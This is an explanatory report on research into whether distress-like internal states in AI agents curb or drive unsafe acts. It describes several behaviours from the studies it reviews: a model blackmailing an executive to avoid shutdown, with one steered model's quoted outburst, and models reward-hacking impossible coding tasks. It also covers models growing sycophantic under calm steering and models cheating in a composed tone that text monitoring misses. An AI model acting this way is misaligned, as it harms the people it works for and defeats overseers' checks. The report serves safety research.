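# Whether distress-like states in AI systems restrain or provoke unsafe actions

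## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Large language models are programs that predict text. Companies now run many of them as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files and sending messages with little supervision. These models have internal states whose effects resemble those of distress, frustration or calm, and researchers can change a model's behavior by altering these states. Nobody has settled whether the unpleasant states make an agent more or less dangerous, and two results published five days apart in April 2026 seem to support opposite answers.

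Two relevant findings came from the AI company Anthropic in April 2026. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), published on April 2, reported that pushing the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation made it more likely to cheat and to commit blackmail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on April 7, described tests of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Pushing an earlier version of that model toward peaceful and relaxed states made it more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete, while pushing it toward frustration or paranoia made such actions less likely.

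One view, here called the accelerating view, is that negative states lead an agent to cheat, deceive or act recklessly, much as a desperate person cuts corners. A second, the braking view, is that negative states lead it to pause, give up, refuse or turn to a human. Both could be right about different acts, so the answer depends largely on what the experimenters changed and what they counted.

In this report, a distress-like state is an internal state of a model that affects its behaviour roughly as distress affects a person's. The term does not mean that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise say that their term, "functional emotions", does not imply any subjective experience.

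### How researchers find an emotion inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of processing layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which several research groups use, has 28 layers and 3,584 activations per token at each layer. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where many concepts correspond to particular directions. An emotion vector is the direction that represents one emotion concept.

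To find these directions, Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 paragraph-long stories, twelve on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations over every token from the fiftieth onward, because the emotion should be apparent by then.

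An average over desperate stories contains much besides desperation: narrative prose, characters, the hundred topics. Subtracting the mean over all the emotions removes what the stories have in common:

v_e = μ_e − μ̄

Here μ_e is the average activation for emotion e, and μ̄ is the average across all 171 emotions. Some unrelated content can survive the subtraction. The researchers therefore also recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the principal components, the directions along which those neutral activations vary most. They kept enough components to account for half of the variance and removed from each emotion vector whatever lay along them:

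ṽ_e = v_e − Σ_k (u_k · v_e) u_k

Each u_k is one neutral component with a length of 1, and the product u_k · v_e measures how much of the emotion vector points in that direction. This last step is a refinement, since the main findings held without it. Anthropic used the same method for Claude Mythos Preview, so a difference in how the vectors were built does not obviously explain the April results.

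What a vector stands for depends on what the researchers subtract. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) applied a similar method to pain in 25 models whose weights anyone can download. They compared the resulting direction with one for generic negative emotion, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.21 when they subtracted control sentences that included fear and negative emotion, and 0.77 when they subtracted neutral text to build both directions. Both numbers are valid, but they come from different contrasts, so readers should ask what a direction labelled "pain" or "desperation" was contrasted with.

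### Probing and steering

Once researchers have a vector they can do two things with it. In probing, they leave the model alone and measure how strongly its activations point along the vector while it works:

z = h · v

Here h is the activation list at some token and layer, v is the vector scaled to a length of 1, and z is the reading. In steering, they change the activations and watch what the model does. A common form of the operation, which Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, set out, is:

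h' = h + α‖h‖v

Here h' is the activations after the change, and ‖h‖ is the length of the original activation vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The dose is set by α. With α = 0.1 the push is a tenth as long as the activation itself, and a negative α pushes away from the emotion. Multiplying by ‖h‖ keeps a given dose comparable across layers, whose activations can differ greatly in size. Sofroniew and colleagues replace ‖h‖ with the average activation length over a large dataset.

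Probing yields correlations. If a probe's desperation reading rises before an agent cheats, the state may be causing the cheating, or a hard task may be causing both. Steering tests whether the state causes the cheating, because the researcher changes the state and keeps the task the same.

A probe can find plenty of emotional information in a model's activations even when the model's own answers depend on it only a little. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used probe readings on eight emotion directions to predict whether tweets were positive or negative, with accuracies of 89% and 91% in two small models. They then deleted those directions from the activations and asked the models themselves to classify tweets. Accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than it did when they deleted random directions with a matched amount of disturbance.

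A strong probe reading at some layer is poor evidence that the signal there affects the model's behavior. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Wang and colleagues got their strongest probe signal for emotion at the last layer, yet steering toward joy there worked no better than steering in a random direction. Steering at four earlier layers together had about 26 times the effect. Part of that gap comes from steering at four layers instead of one, since steering at a single middle layer had much less effect than steering at the four together.

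Steering has weaknesses too. Any large enough push may disturb a model, so careful experiments include random vectors of equal length as a control. Steering doses can also exceed natural levels. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tracked a direction for "this task is going badly" and found that its natural rise before an agent cheated was about a tenth of their effective steering dose. In its tests on Mythos Preview, Anthropic added the vector at every token, whereas natural readings vary with the text. Steering results therefore show what a state can do when it is artificially sustained, but not how much of a model's ordinary misbehaviour it explains.

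### Whether the vectors track emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues found that each vector raised the probability of fitting words (for "desperate", these included "urgent" and "bankrupt") and responded to prompts that described an emotional situation without naming the emotion. In another test, a user writes of feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in overdose, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" reading showed no clear difference between the two messages in the early layers, but in the later layers it was higher for the larger dose, though the user sounded cheerful in both. The vector was tracking the danger in the situation, which could not be detected by looking only for frightening words.

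The researchers also compared the 171 vectors with one another. Psychologists often describe emotions along two dimensions, valence (how negative or positive a state is) and arousal (how intense or activated it is). Panic and sadness are both negative, but panic is high in arousal and sadness is low. The direction along which the emotion vectors differ most, their first principal component, correlated with human ratings of valence at r = 0.81. The second principal component correlated with human ratings of arousal at r = 0.66. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and the comparison covers only the 45 emotions that also appear in the human study. The researchers call this result unsurprising, since simple representations of the words might show a similar pattern, and treat it as a sanity check. The distinction between valence and arousal still matters because "negative states" includes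 both agitated and subdued ones, and there is no reason to assume that both affect an agent's actions in the same way.

The model's stated preferences provide stronger evidence that it uses the vectors. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size and direction of the steering effect closely matched how well each probe had predicted preferences before steering (r = 0.85).

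The vectors encode the emotion operative at a particular point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story, or the assistant, rather than a lasting mood. When Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which the user's feelings should differ from those in a suitable reply, readings at the end of the message barely correlated with readings just before the reply began (r = 0.11). The readings just before the reply did predict its emotional tone (r = 0.87). The researchers found no persistent activity that holds the assistant's emotional state from one sentence to the next, although the model can look back at earlier tokens and recover something like a running state from them. "A desperate model" is therefore shorthand for a model processing text in which desperation is the operative emotion at that point.

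*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) raises a related objection. In biological systems, emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. The paper finds that Claude's representations change its output without any such reorganisation. That is a good reason not to assume that human psychology applies directly to a model, but it matters less for the safety question, which is about changes in output.

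### Functional welfare

Some research uses the term "functional welfare", which is broader than any single emotion. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov introduced the term in 2026 for a model's representation of how well things are going relative to its goals. Ren and colleagues used it for behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) combines the two meanings. It defines a model's functional welfare, relative to a set of goals, as the welfare-like dispositions and behaviours that vary with how well the model represents itself as doing at those goals. "Welfare-like" means similar enough to what would show high or low welfare in a being with moral status.

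They go beyond the narrow definition because knowing that a model represents itself as failing doesn't help much in predicting what it will do next. It might cheat to rescue the task, or it might give up. The broad definition includes too much, such as a taste for pleasant conversations, which is of little use in predicting misconduct on a task. By tying welfare-like behaviour to goals, they aim to keep the part that helps predict how an agent will act.

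### The acts that experiments count

Researchers have measured several different outcomes, some of them harmful and some closer to what one would want from a cautious agent.

| Outcome | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Passes a test or earns a score by a trick instead of doing the task | Edits the test that its code keeps failing |
| Blackmail | Uses a threat to get its way | Threatens someone to prevent its own shutdown |
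| Destructive action | Takes an unauthorised step that is hard to reverse | Alters a live database when the user only asked a diagnostic question |
| Rule-breaking | Does something its instructions forbid | Opens a forbidden answer key |
| Quitting | Stops trying | Abandons a puzzle after repeated rejections |
| Refusal | Declines to go on because the task seems unsafe or wrong | Stops hunting for passwords and flags the task as unsafe |
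| Escalation | Hands the decision to a human | Asks before overwriting a colleague's work |

The categories overlap. For example, an agent that edits a test after a user has told it not to is both reward hacking and breaking a rule. Researchers also disagree about which outcomes are bad. Jhaveri and colleagues gave their model several ways to misbehave and counted quitting as one of them, along with reading the answer key. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used programming tasks with contradictory tests, where no honest solution exists and the right response is to report failure. A state that made an agent more likely to give up would look harmful in the first experiment and protective in the second.

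A state can also make one kind of unsafe action more likely and another less likely. The desperation experiments measured cheating and blackmail, while the Mythos Preview experiments measured destructive actions. The two April results conflict only if we expect a state to affect every kind of unsafe action in the same way. A frustrated agent could hesitate to wipe a database but still rewrite a test after its twentieth failed attempt to fix a bug.

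## Reasons to expect distress to restrain or to provoke misconduct

The argument for the braking view begins with a theory about people. In 1990 the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier described purposeful action as a feedback process, much like a thermostat: a person compares the present state of things with a goal and acts to shrink the difference. They proposed a second process that monitors how quickly the first is succeeding, and they held that this second process produces feelings. If r is the rate at which someone approaches a goal, and r* is the rate they expect or need, then roughly:

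affect = r − r*

A person feels bad when progress falls short of r*, even while getting closer to the goal, and can feel fine while still far from the goal if progress is fast enough.

Jhaveri and colleagues apply this theory to AI agents. In their view, frustration signals that an approach is failing and prompts the agent to try another, while discouragement leads it to withdraw effort from goals it is unlikely to reach. They expect models to develop such states because long tasks contain many setbacks, and after each one the agent has to choose whether to persist, switch methods, ask for help, look for a shortcut or give up. A context-sensitive signal would help it decide where to use its computation.

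### The two arguments, step by step

The braking argument runs as follows:

1. An agent on a long task tracks how well it is doing, and repeated failure puts it in a negative state.
2. The state withdraws effort from the failing goal and makes the agent think longer before its next step, as rumination does in people.
3. The state also lowers the agent's estimate of what its own actions can achieve, which amounts to a reduced sense of agency.
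4. An agent that tries less, thinks longer and doubts its own control takes fewer unauthorised steps, and more often stops, refuses or asks a human.

The evidence for the middle steps is thin. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on Mythos Preview, frustration and paranoia increased the model's deliberation, while peaceful and relaxed states reduced it. The support for a reduced sense of agency comes from research on people. In *All Negative Moods Are Not Equal*, Raghunathan and Pham (1999) argue that anxious people take their feeling as a sign of high uncertainty and little control. The last step does not always follow, because misconduct often takes less work than honesty. Editing a failing test may take one command, while fixing the bug may take hours, so an agent that only wants to save effort has a reason to cheat.

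The accelerating argument shares its starting point with the braking one:

1. Repeated failure puts the agent in a negative state that prompts a change of approach.
2. The state does not determine which approach comes next. As honest methods fail, forbidden ones make up a growing share of those the agent has not tried.
3. If the state is desperation, success comes to matter more and rules come to matter less.
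4. Models learn from text written by humans, in which desperate characters do desperate things, so a model in a desperate state tends to continue the pattern.

The argument from human text is weaker than it looks, because a model could have learned any of several responses to failure. Jhaveri and colleagues note that the same text describes people who are crushed by failure, people who are energised by it and people who barely notice it.

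A toy model shows where the two arguments part ways. Let V be the value the agent places on success, p_h the chance that honest work succeeds, p_c the chance that a trick succeeds, λ the weight of the rule against the trick, and q the value of stopping and reporting failure. The agent takes whichever option scores highest:

honest work: p_h V

trick: p_c V − λ

stopping: q

Suppose V = 10, p_h = 0.5, p_c = 0.9, λ = 5 and q = 2. Honest work scores 5, the trick 4 and stopping 2, so the agent works honestly. After several failures, p_h drops to 0.1 and honest work scores only 1, so the agent uses the trick, which still scores 4. If the failures also discourage the agent, so that V falls to 5, the trick scores −0.5 and the agent stops. If they make it desperate instead, so that λ falls to 2, the trick scores 7 and the agent uses it.

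The two views therefore differ on how a negative state affects V and λ. The example also shows that failure can lead an honest agent to cheat without any distress-like state, because honest work has become less promising. Steering is meant to separate the effect of a distress-like state from the effect of these worse prospects.

It also matters whether an agent can stop. Carver and Scheier observed that people sometimes cannot let go of a failing goal because something more important depends on it, which leaves them no way to relieve the bad feeling. An agent whose instructions forbid it to stop is in a similar position. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) allows that a distressed model might abandon tasks or refuse requests, or might pursue other goals to reduce the distress.

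If distress restrains misconduct, inducing negative states in a steering experiment should increase quitting, refusal and escalation and reduce every kind of misconduct. If distress provokes misconduct, inducing these states should increase reward hacking and blackmail, even when the agent is free to stop. Experimenters should also count the agent's total actions. If a discouraged agent deletes half as many files because it runs half as many commands, it has become less active but no more careful.

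The theory also makes a prediction about pleasant states. *Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior*, a chapter on the same feedback account, holds that positive affect leads to "coasting", a reduction in effort. A contented agent might then do less of everything, including harm, or it might save effort by not checking whether an action is allowed. Both outcomes are consistent with coasting.

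### Why "negative" is too broad a category

Both arguments are about negative states in general, but in people, different negative emotions can push choices in opposite directions. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and chose cautiously, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more risks. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. Lerner and Keltner attributed the difference to how certain and in control people judge themselves to be.

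Raghunathan and Pham had 83 students read a story that induced anxiety (an urgent call from a doctor), sadness (a mother's death) or neither, and then choose between a 6-in-10 chance of $5 and a 3-in-10 chance of $10. Both gambles are worth $3 on average. In this and two further experiments, anxious people leaned toward the safer option and sad people toward the riskier one with the larger reward. Raghunathan and Pham propose that anxiety makes people want to reduce uncertainty, while sadness, which signals that something rewarding is missing, makes them want to replace it.

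If these patterns carry over to agents, each state should have a recognizably different effect on behavior. Neither study covers desperation, so its row in this table follows from the accelerating argument.

| State | What it signals | Predicted conduct of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Danger, uncertainty, little control | More refusal and escalation, fewer destructive actions |
| Anger | Certainty, control, someone to blame | More risky and destructive actions, fewer questions to humans |
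| Sadness | Loss of something rewarding | More quitting, or a stronger pull toward large, risky rewards |
| Desperation | High stakes and few remaining options | More reward hacking and blackmail, above all where stopping is not allowed |

Two theories lead to conflicting predictions about sadness. Carver and Scheier's account implies that sadness leads to withdrawal, while Raghunathan and Pham's implies that it leads to seeking rewards, which for an AI agent could mean pursuing a high score it has not earned.

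Some evidence suggests that language models show the contrast between fear and anger. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, choices between a sure sum and a gamble. In its ordinary state, the model gambled when the gamble was worth more on average. Prompts to act out fear almost eliminated gambling, while prompts to act out anger made it gamble even when the sure sum was worth more. Steering moved its choices in the same directions, but the effects were smaller and less reliable.

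Steering the model toward sadness and prompting it to be sad had opposite effects on its choice between a bet with known 50/50 odds and one with unknown odds. Steering made it more willing to accept the unknown odds, as sadness does in people, while prompting made it less willing. Findings about "sad models" may therefore depend on how the experimenter induced the sadness.

Fear may buy caution at the price of false alarms. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, steered a model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. Without steering, it flagged only 27.0% of the truly unsafe buildings, and it never condemned one that was not unsafe. Adding a fear direction raised the share it caught to 75.7%, while random and happiness directions of matched size had no significant effect. Zhou then asked whether the model had become better at telling buildings apart or merely quicker to call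 them unsafe, using two standard measures:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of unsafe buildings that the model flags, F is the share of other buildings that it flags by mistake, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher d' means the model better distinguishes unsafe buildings from the others, and a lower c means it flags buildings more readily. Fear lowered c by 1.515 and d' by 0.493. These figures imply that the steered model wrongly flagged about ten of the 28 buildings that were not unsafe. A fearful agent might likewise refuse more harmful steps but also many harmless ones, so an experiment that counts only harmful steps would overstate the benefit of fear.

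The human patterns are an uncertain guide. Zhou cites a recent large experiment in which emotions unrelated to the decision did not significantly change people's willingness to take risks. Anthropic's tests on Mythos Preview only partly fit the human patterns. Paranoia, which resembles fear, had a restraining effect, as the table predicts, but so did frustration, which is closer to anger.

### Whether states explain misconduct beyond goals

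Most research attributes model misbehavior either to the model exploiting a gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers intended, as in reward hacking, or to the model strategically pursuing goals that conflict with theirs. Jhaveri and colleagues argue that these explanations are incomplete because both are based on what the model is pursuing. If a model commits blackmail to avoid shutdown, the rate of blackmail should depend on its goals and its understanding of the situation. Yet in Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments, steering toward desperation raised that rate from 22% to 72%, and Jhaveri and colleagues hold that the steering changed neither the goals nor the situation. They add that models steered along a pain direction chose to harm the user even when they gained nothing from it, which is hard to describe as pursuing a goal.

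To support their argument with evidence from outside steering research, they cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to reward-hack went on to commit sabotage in other settings. Models given a prompt describing hacking as acceptable still learned to hack, but did not go on to commit sabotage. The proposed explanation is that models have learned from human text to associate hacking with being a misaligned agent, and that the prompt breaks this association.

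The premise that steering leaves goals unchanged is doubtful. Steering doesn't change the prompt, but it does change the model's activations, which must represent whatever goals the model has. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves found that steering with "blissful" or "hostile" shifted which activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred. Tak and colleagues found something similar when they estimated how their model valued money, using the formula u(x) = x^ρ. Without steering, the model's choices closely fit ρ = 1, which makes ten dollars worth twice as much as five. Steering toward fear changed the model's preferences, in the economist's sense, by pushing ρ below 1, so that each extra dollar counted for less and a sure sum looked better than a gamble with the same average payoff.

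Steering may also change how the model represents its situation. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) proposes that representations of situations, such as having fewer and fewer options, drive behaviour, and that emotion vectors only correlate with them. This is plausible because the stories researchers use to build the desperation vector also describe people running out of options, and subtracting the average over all emotions does not remove that difference. The painkiller test, in which the "terrified" reading followed the danger and not the user's mood, is also consistent with this. In the toy model, steering toward desperation could lower p_h, the agent's estimate that honest work will succeed, without changing its attitude to rules.

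Researchers could check this by asking the steered model about its situation and giving it unrelated choices. The argument would be much stronger if the model blackmailed more often while its beliefs and other preferences stayed the same. Until then, the results support the weaker claim that knowing a model's goals in its ordinary state is not enough to predict what it will do in a distress-like one. That claim is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a long and frustrating task.

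### The objection that welfare measures track nothing

A more basic objection is that talk of AI welfare has no factual content to test. In *Position: AI Welfare Is Bullshit*, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for claims made without regard to whether they are true. They criticize how welfare is measured and take no position on whether AI systems could have morally relevant inner states. Developers shape both the model and the signs by which anyone would judge its welfare, so ordinary training decisions can create or erase the evidence. The paper cites an experiment in which training a model on about 600 question-and-answer pairs asserting that it was conscious shifted its preferences on 20 other matters, including shutdown.

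Safety tests can also be gamed, but Xiao and colleagues argue that real-world failures eventually expose a bad test. When Michigan's automated system for detecting benefit fraud wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, a lawsuit forced changes to the system. An incorrect welfare measure causes no comparable failure, so no one is forced to correct it.

Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare has consequences because it consists of dispositions that affect conduct. A "distress" reading is useful if it helps predict when an agent will break rules, whether or not anything is suffering, and researchers should drop it if it predicts nothing. They respond similarly to the point about training. If developers can train away one sign of distress without changing any other disposition, there was no state worth naming, but if all the dispositions change together, the training has changed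 the state itself.

Three tests have been proposed: different indicators of a distress-like state should rise and fall together, the state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it, and a model trained to be less distressed should still differ from the original when both continue the same conversation.

Agreement between indicators is the least convincing of these. Xiao and colleagues argued that training can make several measures agree even when no common state underlies them. Measures of what models prefer can also depend heavily on the method. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model, and how much is the instrument?* (2026) found that 87.6% of the model-specific signal moved when only the measuring instrument changed.

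Predicting new behaviour is a stronger test, and it also keeps the reply from being circular. If distress simply consisted of cheating and similar acts, it could not explain why an agent cheats. Measuring distress before the act, with a probe built without any examples of misconduct, avoids that problem, although Jhaveri and colleagues' own experiment on repeated rejection only partly passed this test.

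Xiao and colleagues also anticipate the claim that harmful behaviour could validate welfare measures. They answer that harm may have other causes, such as bad objectives or incompetence, and that developers could retrain a system to have the state without acting on it. The functional account could still be true, but the possibility of retraining limits how long any finding stays valid. A probe that predicts cheating in one version of a model may fail to predict it in the next, so users would have to recheck the probe against conduct after each round of training.

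## Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation and calm

The best-known evidence that distress-like states provoke unsafe actions comes from steering experiments that Sofroniew and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Separate sets of experiments tested whether the model would blackmail someone, cheat on a programming task, or agree with something false to please a user. Steering the model toward desperation made blackmail and cheating more common, while steering it toward pleasant states, including calm, made false agreement more common.

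### Blackmail

The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes the blackmail scenario, in which the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that the company is about to shut it down and that the chief technology officer responsible is having an extramarital affair. Without steering, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 22% of runs. The researchers used an early, unreleased snapshot of the model, and the released version rarely behaves this way.

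The "desperate" reading spiked while the model weighed its options and settled on blackmail, then returned to its usual level when the model went back to writing ordinary emails. This timing fits the accelerating view, but the threat of shutdown could have independently caused both the spike and the blackmail. Steering helps separate these explanations. Steering toward desperation raised the blackmail rate to 72%, and steering away from desperation and toward calm cut it to zero. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* attributes the 72% to adding desperation and suppressing calm together, while Jhaveri and colleagues attribute it to desperation alone. If calm was also suppressed, the figure overstates the effect of desperation alone.

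Strong steering might disrupt the model whatever its direction, which could explain some of the rise in blackmail. In a different task, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that steering in a random direction raised the rates of two harmful choices to 35.6% and 26.7%, about as high as steering toward sadness did (39.6% and 24.3%). Disruption is a less convincing explanation of the blackmail results as a whole, because the rate rose with steering toward desperation and fell to zero with steering toward calm. General disruption might make a model erratic, but it would be unlikely to produce changes that match each emotion.

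Anger had a less regular effect. Moderate steering toward anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model exposed the affair to the entire company, which destroyed its leverage. Blackmail takes some restraint, since the blackmailer has to keep the secret and wait for an answer. Strong anger may have removed that restraint while leaving the hostility. Counting only blackmail would make this change look like an improvement, although the officer is no better off.

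Nervousness seems to have held the model back. According to Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior*, reducing the "nervous" vector appeared to remove the model's hesitation and made it more likely to act. This is a magazine's summary, so it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Still, the finding supports the view that distress-like states restrain unsafe actions, even though it comes from the study that supplies the main evidence that they provoke them.

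Nervousness and desperation are both unpleasant and agitated, so neither valence nor arousal can easily explain why they would have opposite effects. A better explanation is that nervousness leads to caution, as anxiety does in people. In the toy model from the previous section, nervousness would increase the expected downside of making a threat, while desperation would raise the value of avoiding shutdown or reduce the weight of the rule against blackmail.

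Steering the model toward calm stopped the blackmail, but steering it away from nervousness made blackmail more likely. If the nervousness result holds, calm involves more than a lack of nervousness, and training a model to be "less anxious" could reduce or increase blackmail, depending on which internal direction the training changed.

### Cheating on impossible programming tasks

The programming tasks had requirements that the model could not honestly meet. In one example from The Decoder, the task was to sum a list of numbers under a time limit too tight for ordinary code. The "desperate" reading climbed steadily as the model's first attempts failed. The model then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and used a shortcut that relied on it. The code passed the tests without solving the general problem, and the reading fell.

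A made-up case shows why this counts as reward hacking. Suppose that every test list is evenly spaced, like 2, 4, 6, 8. The total of such a list is

S = n(a₁ + aₙ)/2

where n is the number of entries, a₁ is the first and aₙ is the last. A function that uses this formula needs only three numbers, however long the list is, so it easily beats the time limit. Given the list 2, 3, 10, however, it returns 18 when the correct total is 15. Anyone who trusted the test results would believe that the function worked.

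The cheating rate rose from about 5% at the lowest level of desperation steering to about 70% at the highest, and steering toward calm lowered it. This increase is not directly comparable with the rise in blackmail from 22% to 72%, which starts from the model's unsteered behaviour.

Steering toward desperation made cheating much more common on these tasks, even though the model could have reported that the requirements were impossible. If negative states generally led an agent to give up or turn to a human, desperation should have made that report more likely and cheating less likely. This is stronger evidence than the blackmail result against the view that negative states generally restrain unsafe actions, because the email assistant's honest alternative was to accept its own shutdown.

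The fall in cheating under calm is harder to interpret. A calm model might report the problem, keep submitting honest code that fails, or stop recognizing that it is failing. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found something similar to the last outcome in another model, Qwen3.6-27B, where strong steering away from desperation disrupted the model's ability to register failure. So a low cheating rate is reassuring only if the model can still detect that its tests have failed.

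Desperation that arises without steering does not always lead to misconduct. Nicole Rust's essay *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* in The Transmitter describes a case where the "desperate" pattern became active when Claude recognised that it had used up much of its computing budget. The model reasoned that it needed to be efficient and went on with the remaining tasks. It could respond honestly to this pressure by working faster, whereas extra effort could not help on the impossible tasks.

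### Misconduct without emotional language

Reducing calm and increasing desperation produced similar amounts of cheating but very different writing. When the researchers reduced calm, the model's text included words in capitals, questions about whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebration when the tests passed. In the blackmail scenario, it included the line "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." When the researchers increased desperation, the model's reasoning sometimes read as methodical and composed, even when it cheated.

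A developer who screens an agent's written reasoning for signs of distress would catch the outbursts but miss the cheating done in a calm tone. Jhaveri and colleagues found similar evidence in an unsteered model, Gemma 3 27B, which they gave chances to misbehave after varying numbers of rejections. They compared readings from frustration and desperation probes with another model's rating of how frustrated the text sounded. After adjustment for the number of rejections, a one-standard-deviation increase in either probe reading was associated with a 0.27 increase in the log-odds of misconduct, or about 1.3 times the odds. The text rating did not predict misconduct, so the probes had an advantage, though a modest one.

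Training may explain why the two kinds of steering produce such different prose. The Decoder reports that post-training, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned to act as an assistant, strengthened subdued states such as "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened intense ones such as "exasperated". A model that has learned to sound composed might still do so when added desperation changes its choices, whereas subtracting calm might disrupt that composed style directly. The steering results do not prove this explanation, but if it is correct, further training toward a calm tone could hide the warning signs without removing the tendency to cheat.

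Anthropic proposes watching for spikes in desperation or panic readings as an early warning. It also argues that models should let emotional states show, because suppressing them could amount to learned deception.

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Hiranya Peiris, an astronomer at Cambridge, argues that if desperation really drove the cheating, more desperation should produce visibly desperate behaviour. The model instead stayed composed while cheating, so Peiris interprets the desperation vector as only a proxy for the model's situation. Reducing calm also increased cheating, but the model was then visibly agitated.

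The argument assumes that an internal state must show in the prose. This has some basis, because the "desperate" vector does make words associated with desperation more likely. But a system that has learned to write in a particular manner could easily express a state in its choices rather than its tone. In the experiment, desperation steering sharply increased cheating and sometimes left the tone unchanged. This is nearly the reverse of Peiris's other claim, that the steering changed the tone of the output without changing the outcome.

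Steering still cannot show whether the vector represents an emotion or a situation. Someone monitoring an agent can use the vector's activation in either case, as long as the emotion and the situation occur together. The monitor would miss a dangerous situation that human writers do not usually associate with desperation.

### Pleasant states and sycophancy

The Transmitter reports that steering Claude toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, so that it agreed with inaccurate statements. Steering toward calm, which reduced blackmail and cheating, therefore also made the model worse at telling users they were wrong.

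An agent that readily agrees with users can be dangerous, even though it looks cooperative. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a folder and mistakenly says that a backup exists. An agreeable agent may delete the only copy instead of checking the claim and objecting. This example is an extrapolation, because Sofroniew and colleagues measured agreement in conversation, not destructive actions.

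Jhaveri and colleagues recommend giving models a history of success or failure before a safety test begins. Most tests start with a fresh conversation and so examine the model in only one state. Such tests may miss the cheating or giving up that goes with low states and the sycophancy and compliance that go with high ones.

### Artificial scenarios and doses

In the blackmail scenario, an assistant finds in the same inbox a threat to its existence and a secret about the person behind it. This resembles the plot of a thriller, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction may recognise the pattern. Because emotion vectors also track the feelings of characters, steering toward desperation might lead the model to write a more desperate character. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross give some support to this reading. They point out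 that the same emotion produces variable patterns of activity in human brains, and argue that Claude's consistent vectors look more like learned representations of what emotion words mean.

The 72% figure would then depend on how much the situation resembles a story, and would be weak evidence of how often an assistant would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office. The behavior could still do harm, because an agent playing a desperate character can send a real email. The programming tasks are less open to this objection, because programmers do encounter faulty tests and unreasonable time limits.

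Another reason for caution is that steering can push activations far beyond the levels they reach naturally. The results show that desperation can produce misconduct in this model, but not that it accounts for most of the 22% of runs in which the unsteered model chose blackmail.

### Attempts to repeat the findings on other models

Outside researchers cannot steer Claude, because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. Sofroniew and colleagues also did not release their code or stories, so others have had to rebuild the method on open models.

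The internal structure has replicated fairly well. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of 205,200 stories and extracted representations of the same 171 emotions from Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training. The main axis matched human valence ratings at r = 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second axis matched arousal ratings at r = 0.67, but only with the full set of emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated.

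*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found valence correlations that peaked at 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. The arousal correlation peaked above 0.40 in both models with one set of stories but stayed at about 0.2 or below with the other. The two studies show that other models represent emotions in a similar way, but neither tested steering, so it remains open whether desperation makes those models misbehave.

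Three projects did steer other models toward or away from desperation, with mixed results. *Gemotions*, an independent replication, ran the blackmail scenario on a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B, with 100 trials in each of four conditions. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used their impossible programming tasks, and Jhaveri and colleagues pooled several kinds of misconduct. The table compares their misconduct rates with Claude's. A dash marks a combination with no comparable figure.

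| Model and task | No steering | Toward desperation | Toward calm or away from desperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot, blackmail | 22% | 72% | 0% |
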